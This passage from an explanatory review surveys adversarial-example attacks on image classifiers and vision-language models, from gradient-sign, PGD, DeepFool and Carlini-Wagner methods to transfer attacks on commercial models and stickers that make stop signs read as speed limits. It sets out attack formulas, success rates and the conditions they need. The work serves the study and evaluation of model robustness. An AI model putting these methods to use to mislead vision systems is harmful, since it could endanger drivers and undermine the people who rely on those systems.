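For a linear model, the gradient of the loss on a label is the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weights, minus that label's weights. The average here is (0.16, −0.24, 0.47, 0.46).

For the non-targeted step, we subtract the weights for "stop" and get (0.16, −0.24, 0.47, −0.54). The signs are (+, −, +, −), and we add ε times these to the image. For a targeted step towards "speed limit", we subtract that class's weights instead and get (2.16, −3.24, 2.47, 0.46). This time we move against the gradient, so the pixels change in the directions (−, +, −, −). With ε = 0.1, the results are:

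| Step | Altered image | Stop | Give way | Speed limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Stop |
| Non-targeted | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.6 | Give way |
| Targeted | (0.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Speed limit |

Both attacks succeed, but the targeted one only narrowly. The non-targeted step works for any ε above 0.044, while the targeted step needs more than 0.0875. At ε = 0.05, the attacker could make the model misread the sign, but not as a speed limit. The non-targeted step also made "speed limit" less likely.

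Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign method is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, so no other perturbation within the L∞ limit increases the loss more. With three or more classes this is not guaranteed, because the gradient on the true label combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, and the combined direction may not be the best way to reach any of them.

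The non-targeted version was still very effective against the networks of the time. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, it caused error rates of 99.9% in a ten-class linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

### Many small steps

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which becomes a poor guide further away. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

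x′ ← clip(x′ + α × sign(∇loss(x′, y)))

After each step, the clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. A targeted attack changes the plus sign to a minus and replaces y with t. The experiments set α to one brightness level out of 255 and used 20 steps for a budget of 16/255.

The experiments used both methods to attack a network called Inception v3 on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The one-step method halved the accuracy with a budget of 2/255, but larger budgets barely lowered it further until 32/255. At 128/255 accuracy was almost zero, but people couldn't recognise the pictures either. The repeated version fooled the network more often, with finer changes that left the pictures recognisable.

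In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues describe the repeated method as projected gradient descent (PGD). Projection moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it, which for an L∞ budget is the same as clipping. The researchers also started the search from random points within the budget, since a search that always starts in the same place can get stuck.

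To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find a much higher loss than PGD does. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient attacks too. But they acknowledge that gradient attacks could miss isolated points with a much higher loss.

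### DeepFool

The sign method and PGD keep the perturbation within a size limit that the attacker sets in advance. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes any error. It repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the model. Because the search tends to stop exactly on the boundary, DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

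In the road-sign example, the boundary with "give way" is at an L2 distance of 0.083 and the boundary with "speed limit" is at 0.165. DeepFool therefore changes the image by (0.035, −0.052, 0.052, −0.017), plus the extra 2%, and the answer becomes "give way". The attacker cannot choose the new answer, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a software collection of attacks, says that DeepFool "cannot be used in the targeted case".

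DeepFool's perturbations were about five times shorter than those of the sign method on small images, and 13 and 25 times shorter on two ImageNet networks. Part of this advantage comes from how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it. They compared L2 lengths, although the sign method changes every pixel by the full amount its L∞ limit allows. They also used the same limit for every image in a dataset, set large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly shorter than those found by the search of Szegedy and colleagues, which also minimises L2 length, but DeepFool was many times faster.

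### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the targeted problem in 2016, in order to break a defence called defensive distillation. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimised the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for missing the target, but they built the penalty from logits instead of probabilities:

max(highest logit among the other classes − z_t, −κ)

The first part is the strongest rival's lead over the target. In the road-sign example, with "speed limit" as the target, this starts at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how confident the wrong answer has to be. With κ = 0, the penalty reaches its minimum once the target ties with its strongest rival. With κ = 0.5, it keeps falling until the target leads by 0.5. A more confident wrong answer requires a larger budget. For the sign step in the example, a lead of 0.5 would raise the necessary ε from 0.0875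 to 0.15. For a non-targeted attack, the penalty can instead use the true class's lead over its strongest rival.

They had tried seven penalties on the same images, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of the worst. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which most earlier attacks had used. They attribute this to the target's probability, which is close to zero near the original image and hardly responds to small changes. The penalty therefore needs an enormous weight for the search to make progress. Once the probability starts to rise, that same weight drives the search quickly towards the target without keeping the perturbation small. With a penalty based on the target's logit, a single weight works throughout because the logit rises almost steadily.

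Carlini and Wagner handled the box constraint by writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1) ÷ 2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w. While developing the attack, they tested 20 values of the penalty's weight for each image, with 10,000 steps per value. They also rounded the results to the 256 brightness levels of a real image file before counting successes. Earlier work had mostly skipped this step, which matters when the perturbation is only a level or two.

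### What it costs to choose the target

Carlini and Wagner ran each attack towards a random wrong class (the average case), the easiest one (the best case for the attacker) and the hardest (the worst case). For ImageNet, where trying all 999 would have taken too long, they approximated the two extremes with 100 random classes per image. Their attacks succeeded every time, with these average perturbations:

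| Norm | Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| L∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| L0 | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
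| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| L0 | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Targeting the easiest class is in effect a non-targeted attack, and the results table lists it as "untargeted" for ImageNet.

Choosing the target always means the attacker must change the image more, but how much more depends on the norm. If the attacker may change every pixel a little, the hardest ImageNet class needs only 2.5 times as large a change as the easiest. If the attacker must leave most pixels alone, the hardest class requires changing about a hundred times as many pixels as the easiest, or 6% of the image instead of 0.05%. In all three norms, the ratio between hardest and easiest is highest for ImageNet. This would make sense if more classes put the nearest one closer and the furthest one further away, although the networks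 and image sizes differed too.

The CIFAR-10 ratios are probably a little too high, because the network was only 80% accurate and an image it already misclassifies needs no perturbation in the best case. If a fifth of the images counted as zero, leaving them out would raise the best-case L2 figure from 0.17 to about 0.21 and lower the ratio from 3.0 to 2.4.

Carlini and Wagner claim that they could give an ImageNet picture any label they liked by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by one level, or 1/255 (about 0.004). Their averages support this for the easiest target class, but a random target took a change of 0.006 (about one and a half levels) and the hardest took 0.01 (about two and a half). Some images may have needed less than the average, but "any desired label" overstates the typical result. Nobody would see changes of even two or three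 levels.

Weaker algorithms make the gap between the two kinds of attack look much wider. On ImageNet, the one-step sign method reached the easiest class for every image with an average distortion of 0.004, the same as Carlini and Wagner's attack. However large the step, it reached a random class for only 2% of images and the hardest class for none. The repeated version reached a random class for 99% of images and the hardest class for 98%. An experiment that finds targeted attacks nearly impossible may therefore be measuring the limits of its algorithm rather than those of the network.

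### Trivial errors and the least likely class

On ImageNet, a non-targeted attack can succeed while causing only a trivial error. The labels include many breeds of dog, and Kurakin and colleagues observed that an attack that only lowers the score of the true label may just make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, as many people would. This is less of a problem on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which each have only ten, quite distinct classes.

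To get more interesting mistakes, they used the targeted version of their repeated attack, with t set to the class the network considered least likely for the original image. In a well-trained network, this class is usually very different from the true one, so the network might classify a dog as an aeroplane.

In the comparison on 50,000 images, pushing images towards the least likely class made the network misclassify most of them, even when the allowed changes were fairly small. The comparison measures accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the attack produced the target class. A dog labelled "wolf" counts as an error even if the target was "aeroplane".

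The fine adjustments were also fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed their images and photographed them with a phone. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, images made with the one-step sign method survived this best and least-likely-class images worst.

Non-targeted attacks produce some of the 999 possible wrong answers more often than others. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes such an attack, which runs pictures through optimised image filters. At one strength, an ImageNet network answered "window screen" in 39% of the successful attacks. At another, "swing" was the most common answer, with 20%. An attacker who tests the attack beforehand can therefore have a fair idea of which error to expect, but cannot choose it.

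### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks on photographs up to *Almost for Free* compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern v that changes the label of most pictures when added to them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) require the size of v to stay within a budget and the label of x + v to differ from that of x for at least a chosen share of natural images x.

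Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the current pattern already changes a picture's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that would change the label, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result to fit the budget if necessary. It goes through the set repeatedly until the pattern changes the labels of enough pictures.

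The patterns were computed from 10,000 training pictures and could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. They changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new pictures across six ImageNet networks. For one network, a pattern computed from only 500 pictures, half the number of classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of new pictures. These rates count any change of label, including changes to pictures that the network had already mislabeled.

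The algorithm is non-targeted, but most pictures ended up in a few "dominant" classes, as with the filters. The researchers suggest that these classes take up large regions of the space of images, so moving a picture in one fixed direction tends to put it in one of them.

An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation without knowing what picture the model will receive. This matters for a moving camera, which never captures exactly the same scene twice. In these experiments, however, the researchers still added the pattern directly to the pixel values.

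### Do current models still fail?

Modern image models without special training to resist attack still fail almost completely when attacked. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), CLIP, which matches images to text, averaged 61.4% accuracy over eight image collections without an attack and 0.0% under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an undefended face-recognition network's accuracy fell from 95.8% to zero at about 8/255, whether the attack pushed away from the true identity or towards particular wrong ones. The test counted any misidentification as a success, so it didn't measure how often an attacker could pass for a chosen person.

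Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used a different budget, the sum of all the changes in an image. For ImageNet they set it at 20, enough to move 20 colour values from one end of the range to the other. Three attacks succeeded on 86% to 90% of the images that an older type of network had labelled correctly, and on 64% to 76% of those that a vision transformer had labelled correctly. The attacks kept at least 95% of their success when no value could change by more than 16/255 of the range, so they didn't rely on large changes to a few pixels.

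Networks trained on adversarial examples resist attacks better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four such ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, under a standard battery of attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The best network's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 62.3%, and the worst's from 71.0% to 42.2%. Even the best network therefore mislabelled about a fifth of the images it had labelled correctly before the attacks, although the changes to the images were hard to see.

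Much recent work concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. These models have no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, measured accuracy on questions about pictures under non-targeted PGD. Both models they tested became less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA-1.5, although it was less accurate to begin with.

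Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, compared both kinds of attack on four open models. They attacked only the vision encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. Another language model then judged whether the description no longer matched the original picture (non-targeted) or matched a second, randomly chosen picture (targeted). At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the success rates were:

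| Model | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Much of the resistance to targeted attacks that Zini and colleagues found probably reflects their method, because a stronger one did far better on a model from the same Qwen2.5-VL family. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, adjusted the picture so that the model's internal description of each patch matched that of the corresponding patch in a target picture. They counted a success only if the model named the target object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was. The attack worked on 66% of picture pairs at 8/255. The two studies used different pictures, and possibly models of different sizes, so their figures are not directly comparable.

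On the newer Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues replaced the object completely in 38% of pairs at 4/255. In 81%, the model at least confirmed that the target object was present, so it often reported a mixture of the two pictures. They also adapted an older attack that targets the picture as a whole. At 16/255, it made the model deny the original object in 31% of pairs but name the target in only about 0.5%. Suppressing the true answer and producing a chosen one are evidently separate tasks.

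All of these are open models, because outsiders need published parameters to run a white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues state that they measured what it takes to change a model's output, not what a deployable attack would take. Their perturbations don't have to survive compression or resizing. On video, changing each pixel by a single brightness level replaced the object completely in 36% of cases, but only if the model sampled the video at the frame rate the attackers had assumed. At any other rate, it would pick frames they had not altered.

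## Experiments on models the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker without access to a model's parameters can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model and rely on it to fool the real one too, or send the real model many queries and use its outputs to estimate how to change the input. Both methods are harder when the attacker wants a specific wrong output. In the early transfer experiments, examples made to produce a target label on one model hardly ever produced that label on another.

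### Attacking through a surrogate

The attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack, targeted or non-targeted, on the surrogate. A targeted example is harder to transfer to the real model than a non-targeted one, which only has to leave that model's region for the true class. The targeted example has to land in the real model's region for the target class, but the attacker can only aim at where that region lies in the surrogate.

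Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that attackers who train a surrogate on their own data depend partly on luck. If they can query the real model, they can improve their chances by training the surrogate to copy its answers, which brings the two models' decision boundaries closer. According to Liu and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that this works against machine-learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, using small images such as handwritten digits.

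### Attacking through queries

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can measure the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. In the four-pixel road-sign example from the previous section, raising the second pixel by 0.01 increases the probability of "speed limit" from 22.9% to 23.7% and lowers that of "give way" from 30.9% to 30.1%. Five queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel, show how every pixel affects every class. The same five queries are enough to compute a single sign step, whether targeted or non-targeted.

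Estimating one gradient for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take 150,529 queries. Attackers therefore shift many pixels at once in random directions and average the results, which gives a rougher estimate from far fewer queries. They have to repeat the estimate as the image changes, and a targeted attack needs more repeats because it has to change the image more. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the length of the perturbation, an average target would take about 1.5 to 2 times as many queries as a non-targeted attack, based on the lengths that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured. This estimate is rough, since the search could take longer if the image has to pass through other classes before it reaches the target.

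The two goals differ more if the model returns only its top label. Small changes to a photograph of a stop sign then all produce the answer "stop", so the attacker learns nothing from them. Instead, the attacker can start from a different image that already gets a wrong answer and move it towards the photograph while the answer stays wrong. By repeatedly halving the interval between the two images, the attacker can locate the boundary where the answer changes to within a thousandth of the original distance in ten queries. The attacker then tries small moves along the boundary that bring the image closer to the photograph.

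A non-targeted attacker can start from any image the model doesn't label "stop", even random noise, and can accept any wrong label along the way. A targeted attacker has to start from an image the model already labels "speed limit" and reject every change that leads to another label, so a targeted attack wastes more queries.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) compares attacks that search by querying the target model with attacks that use a surrogate. Searching by queries generally takes much longer per image but doesn't require training a surrogate first, so it can suit an attacker who needs only a few images.

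### One hundred images and five networks

Liu and colleagues were the first to test whether target labels transfer. They chose 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all labelled correctly: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They computed adversarial examples on one network and fed them to the other four.

The non-targeted examples transferred well. The other networks labelled only 5% to 39% of them correctly, depending on the pair of networks. Examples did not always transfer better between networks of similar design. Those computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those computed on the other two ResNets did. The targeted examples worked every time on the network they were computed on, but the other networks gave the target label for only 0% to 4% of them. The highest rate was still only 10% when the target just had to be among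 a network's five most probable labels.

They then attacked four networks at once and kept the fifth for testing. For a targeted attack, they averaged the four networks' probabilities for the target t and minimised

−log(¼ × (p₁(t) + p₂(t) + p₃(t) + p₄(t)))

The hope was that an image that fools four networks exploits a weakness they share, and that a fifth network may share it too. The table gives each attack's success rate under that attack's own criterion. The size of the change is the root-mean-square change per value, in brightness levels out of 255.

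| Attack | Size of change | Success on the surrogates | Success on unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted, one surrogate | 23 | 100% | 61–95% |
| Targeted, one surrogate | 23 | 100% | 0–4% |
| Non-targeted, four surrogates | 17 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Targeted, four surrogates | 30 | 63–99% | 11–46% |

Targeted transfer became possible with several surrogates, but it remained far less reliable than non-targeted transfer and took a perturbation almost twice as large. The targeted success rate was 38% to 46% when the held-out network was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The surrogates included two other ResNets whenever a ResNet was held out, but no network closely related to VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, which may explain much of the difference.

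These are large perturbations. The usual L∞ limit of 16/255 caps the root-mean-square change at 16 levels. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2 levels, the examples still fooled the network they came from but did not transfer well.

They also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, without using any queries to prepare them. They knew neither its model nor its training data. Its labels differed from ImageNet's, so they judged by eye whether an answer was close to the target. The service mislabelled most of the non-targeted images. Of the targeted images computed on VGG-16, 57% got labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% got labels close to the target. With four surrogates, these figures rose to 76% and 18%. The standard for "close to the target" could be generous. One of the successes was a photograph of a viaduct with the target "window screen",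 for which Clarifai returned "window", "wall", "old", "decoration" and "design".

### Why the error transfers and the label doesn't

The transfer is surprising because the gradients of any two of these networks were almost at right angles for most images. A very small step in the direction that most increases one network's loss therefore has little effect on another's. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to perturbations that line up with the models' weights, and had tested this explanation on smaller images. Liu and colleagues found that it fails for the ImageNet networks.

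To see what happens further out, they took one photograph, of an anemone fish, and moved it along VGG-16's gradient and in a random direction at right angles to it. They recorded each network's label at every point of the resulting plane. Each of the five networks gave the correct label only in a region around the original image, and the edges of these regions lined up well. The regions were also narrower along VGG-16's gradient than in the random direction. A change large enough to move the image out of one network's region will therefore usually move it out of the others' too.

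Outside those regions, the networks disagreed about the image's label, which is why a non-targeted attack can transfer even when a target label does not. The plane also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels for any network, so a single step along a gradient has little chance of reaching a target chosen in advance. VGG-16's correct region had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked, so a tiny perturbation that moves an image into that hole fools only VGG-16.

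The researchers drew a second plane along the direction of a targeted attack on four networks. The regions that those networks classified as the target nearly coincided. ResNet-101, which the researchers had left out of the attack, also had a target region in this plane, but a much smaller one. Attacking several networks at once seems to move the image into a region that they all classify as the target, and an unseen network may do the same, though over a smaller area. These results all come from planes around a single photograph, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it.

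### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a competition for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference with separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. The attack programs could not query the defences. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers set the L∞ budget at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 and gave the program 500 seconds. An attack's score was the share of its attempts, across every defence and image, that met its goal.

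The best of 91 non-targeted attacks scored 0.78, and the best of 65 targeted attacks scored 0.40. Both came from the TsAIL team at Tsinghua University. The non-targeted attack that was strongest in the worst case still succeeded on 34% of images against the defence that resisted it most. Every targeted attack had at least one defence against which it never produced the target label.

TsAIL's method adds momentum to the repeated sign attack. For a non-targeted attack, each step is

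g ← μ × g + ∇loss ÷ ‖∇loss‖₁, then x′ ← x′ + α × sign(g)

The running total g includes earlier gradients, so a quirk of the surrogates at one point affects the path less. The team set μ to 1, took ten steps and attacked eight networks at once by averaging their logits.

For the targeted track, the team reported observing no transfer. It therefore attacked a few widely used public networks, presumably hoping that many defenders had built on them. If so, the score of 0.40 largely reflects how many defences resembled a model the attackers already had, and overstates how well target labels transferred to unfamiliar networks. The scores are also hard to compare with the 2016 results, because the competition's classifiers were built to resist attack and its attackers were allowed smaller perturbations.

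### Commercial multimodal models

Recent work on targeted transfer mostly concerns commercial vision-language models. As in the white-box tests on open models, the attacker chooses a target picture instead of a label. The attack succeeds if the model, given the altered image, describes the target picture.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, achieved an average success rate of 77.1% on ten models they could not inspect, at a budget of 16/255. The rates ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3, and included 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also tried smaller budgets on six of the models, where the average rate was 47.7% at 8/255 and 67.3% at 12/255, compared with 81.4% at 16/255. Their method took about four minutes per image on one high-end consumer graphics card and sent no queries to the target models until the final test.

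The surrogates are three versions of CLIP. At each of 300 steps, the program takes random crops of the altered image and the target picture and runs them through all three. It then adjusts the pixels so that the surrogates represent the altered image more like the target picture and its captions, and less like captions of the original. To keep the perturbation from relying on the quirks of one surrogate, the program compares representations from several late layers instead of only the last, switches off random parts of the surrogates, and penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates or crops than on others.

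More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% with reasoning turned off and 70% at high reasoning effort. Newer versions aren't consistently safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack. It succeeded less often on GPT-5.4 than on the older GPT-4o (60.8% against 92.5%), but more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6 (76.5% against 69.2%).

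### What counted as success

In both studies, the model under attack described the altered image and the target picture, and a language model rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success. The language model's instructions were to ignore fine detail and to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details".

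Judging a description is less strict than matching a label, because a description can combine details from the original and target pictures. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to make models see sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a red vehicle, and some also mentioned a Yamaha logo. Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

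Wang and colleagues show how much depends on the threshold:

| Similarity required | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 76.5% |
| Above 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 60.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 49.6% |
| Above 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 30.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 20.6% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

The threshold in the bottom row is probably too strict, because it requires nearly identical meaning, which even two descriptions of the same unaltered picture might not have. A threshold of 0.7, where the judge's instructions require the core meaning to match, seems a fairer test of whether the attacker got the intended result. At that threshold, the attack on GPT-5.4 worked about one time in three.

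*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used an even lower threshold of 0.3, but also checked the descriptions for three keywords from the target. Its attack succeeded on 93% of images with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying these models. A second version used 121 queries per image to find which parts of the picture most affected the model's answers and concentrated the perturbation there, raising the rates to 97%, 85% and 70%. With only 100 images per test, these differences are small, so the queries may have added little. Across both versions, the descriptions matched at least one keyword 73% to 91% of the time, but all three only 10% to 22% of the time.

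Success rates for the same attack on the same model also vary so much between studies that any single figure is hard to rely on. Nie and colleagues found that M-Attack, a method from 2025, succeeded on 42.8% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9%, even though they used a lower threshold for success. The wording of the request may partly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues, who measured 44.2% for M-Attack on Claude 4.6, asked for one sentence of at most 20 words, which leaves little room to mention remains of the original picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy simply asked the model to describe the image.

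### Why targeted transfer improved

The looser criterion explains only part of the rise from the success rates of 0% to 4% in 2016. Nie and colleagues also tested older methods under their own criterion, and two of them, COA and AnyAttack, succeeded on just 0.6% and 2.1% of attempts against the ten commercial models. The perturbations have also become smaller. None of the 2026 attacks changed any value by more than 16 levels, while the targeted perturbations that Liu and colleagues computed on four networks averaged about 30.

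There is strong evidence that better optimisation improves these attacks. With the same three surrogates and the same budget, M-Attack averaged 39.7% on six commercial models, while the method of Nie and colleagues averaged 81.4%. Some of that gain came from giving the program captions as well as pictures, but the method still reached 64.2% without captions. The full method reached 60% even with a single surrogate.

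More varied surrogates also help. When Wang and colleagues added two models of other types to M-Attack's three CLIP surrogates, its average success rate on six open models rose from 56% to 68%. Their own method averaged 88% with the same five surrogates, so in this comparison changing the algorithm helped more than adding surrogates. M-Attack's largest gain, 23 percentage points, was on InternVL3-78B, which belongs to the same family as one of the added surrogates, a small model.

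That gain suggests transfer is easier between models with related image encoders, but it is less clear how far this explains the results on commercial products. Nie and colleagues compared the late layers of CLIP with those of two open multimodal models and found that they arrange the same pictures in similar ways. The makers of most commercial models don't disclose their encoders, so outsiders can't run this comparison on them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show ten encoders focusing on quite different parts of one image, which suggests the similarity has limits. Similar representations probably do help, since a perturbation computed entirely on CLIP could hardly make GPT-5.4 describe a chosen scene otherwise. But they can't explain the difference between old and new methods that attacked the same models using the same surrogates.

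## Driving: printed signs, road markings and simulated drives

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot set the exact pixel values the model receives, because the weather, the camera and the car's movement all change them. Researchers have tested printed signs, patterned road surfaces and simulated drives to find out whether adversarial examples survive these changes, and whether a wrong label makes a car do anything dangerous.

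### What changes between a sign and a camera

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles to attacking a physical road sign. The distance and angle between camera and sign change constantly as a car approaches. Light and weather vary, and dirt can cover the lens or the sign. The attacker can alter the sign but not whatever is behind it. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras can't register very faint changes.

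Distance alone can erase a perturbation. In the four-pixel road-sign example, the non-targeted step was (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1). From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers two neighbouring areas of the sign and records their average, so the changes cancel out to (0, 0). A coarser pattern, (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1), would still leave (+0.1, −0.1).

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such changes into the search itself, a method they call expectation over transformation. At every step, the program applies random transformations t to the altered image x′, such as rotating, shrinking or darkening it. It then adjusts x′ to raise the average, over these transformations, of

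log p(target | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))

The first term is high if the model still gives the target label after the transformation. The second penalises differences from the original image x that remain visible after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A pattern that works from only one viewpoint scores poorly on average, so the search moves away from it.

The method worked well on simulated changes of view. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target, and tested each one under 1,000 new random transformations. The network gave the target label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed two objects with altered surfaces and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints:

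| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Under the non-targeted criterion, which counts any wrong label as a success, the attack succeeded in 98% and 90% of photographs of the two objects. Changes of view that the simulation did not capture perfectly therefore prevented the attacker's chosen label more often than they restored the correct one.

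### Why physical perturbations are visible

Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work under a wider range of conditions. The attacker also has to fit the whole perturbation onto the object and make it strong enough for a camera to pick up. Most physical attacks therefore use a patch, such as a black sticker on a red sign. The attacker may change this limited area as much as necessary, so a per-pixel limit such as 8/255 is hardly relevant.

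In these attacks, a "small" change is one that looks unremarkable. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to resemble graffiti, which people are used to ignoring on signs. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) changed only the red part of a stop sign and left the white lettering intact. They acknowledge that people would probably notice the change and that a trained person might guess its purpose, but they expect people to still read it as a stop sign.

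This looser standard makes some successes less surprising. One of the signs, designed to make a detector report a sports ball, looks as if someone has painted a baseball or tennis ball in the corner, so the detector's output is partly right.

### The 2017 stop-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers of road signs. One recognised 17 kinds of US sign with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on a German collection of signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. They had full access to both classifiers. Their target labels were "speed limit 45" for the first and "speed limit 80" for the second.

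For the stationary test, they photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that received the target label:

| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
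|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US | 67% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The US classifier labelled the unaltered stop signs correctly in every baseline test, so the posters and stickers caused its errors. The German classifier labelled 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 stop-sign images correctly. But some attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the US classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

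The researchers also cropped every image to the sign by hand, which a car cannot do. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of images with the black and white stickers that were given the target label fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The share given any wrong label was still 90% and 100%, respectively. As with the turtle and the baseball, the attack caused errors more reliably than it produced the target label.

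### Would a moving car notice?

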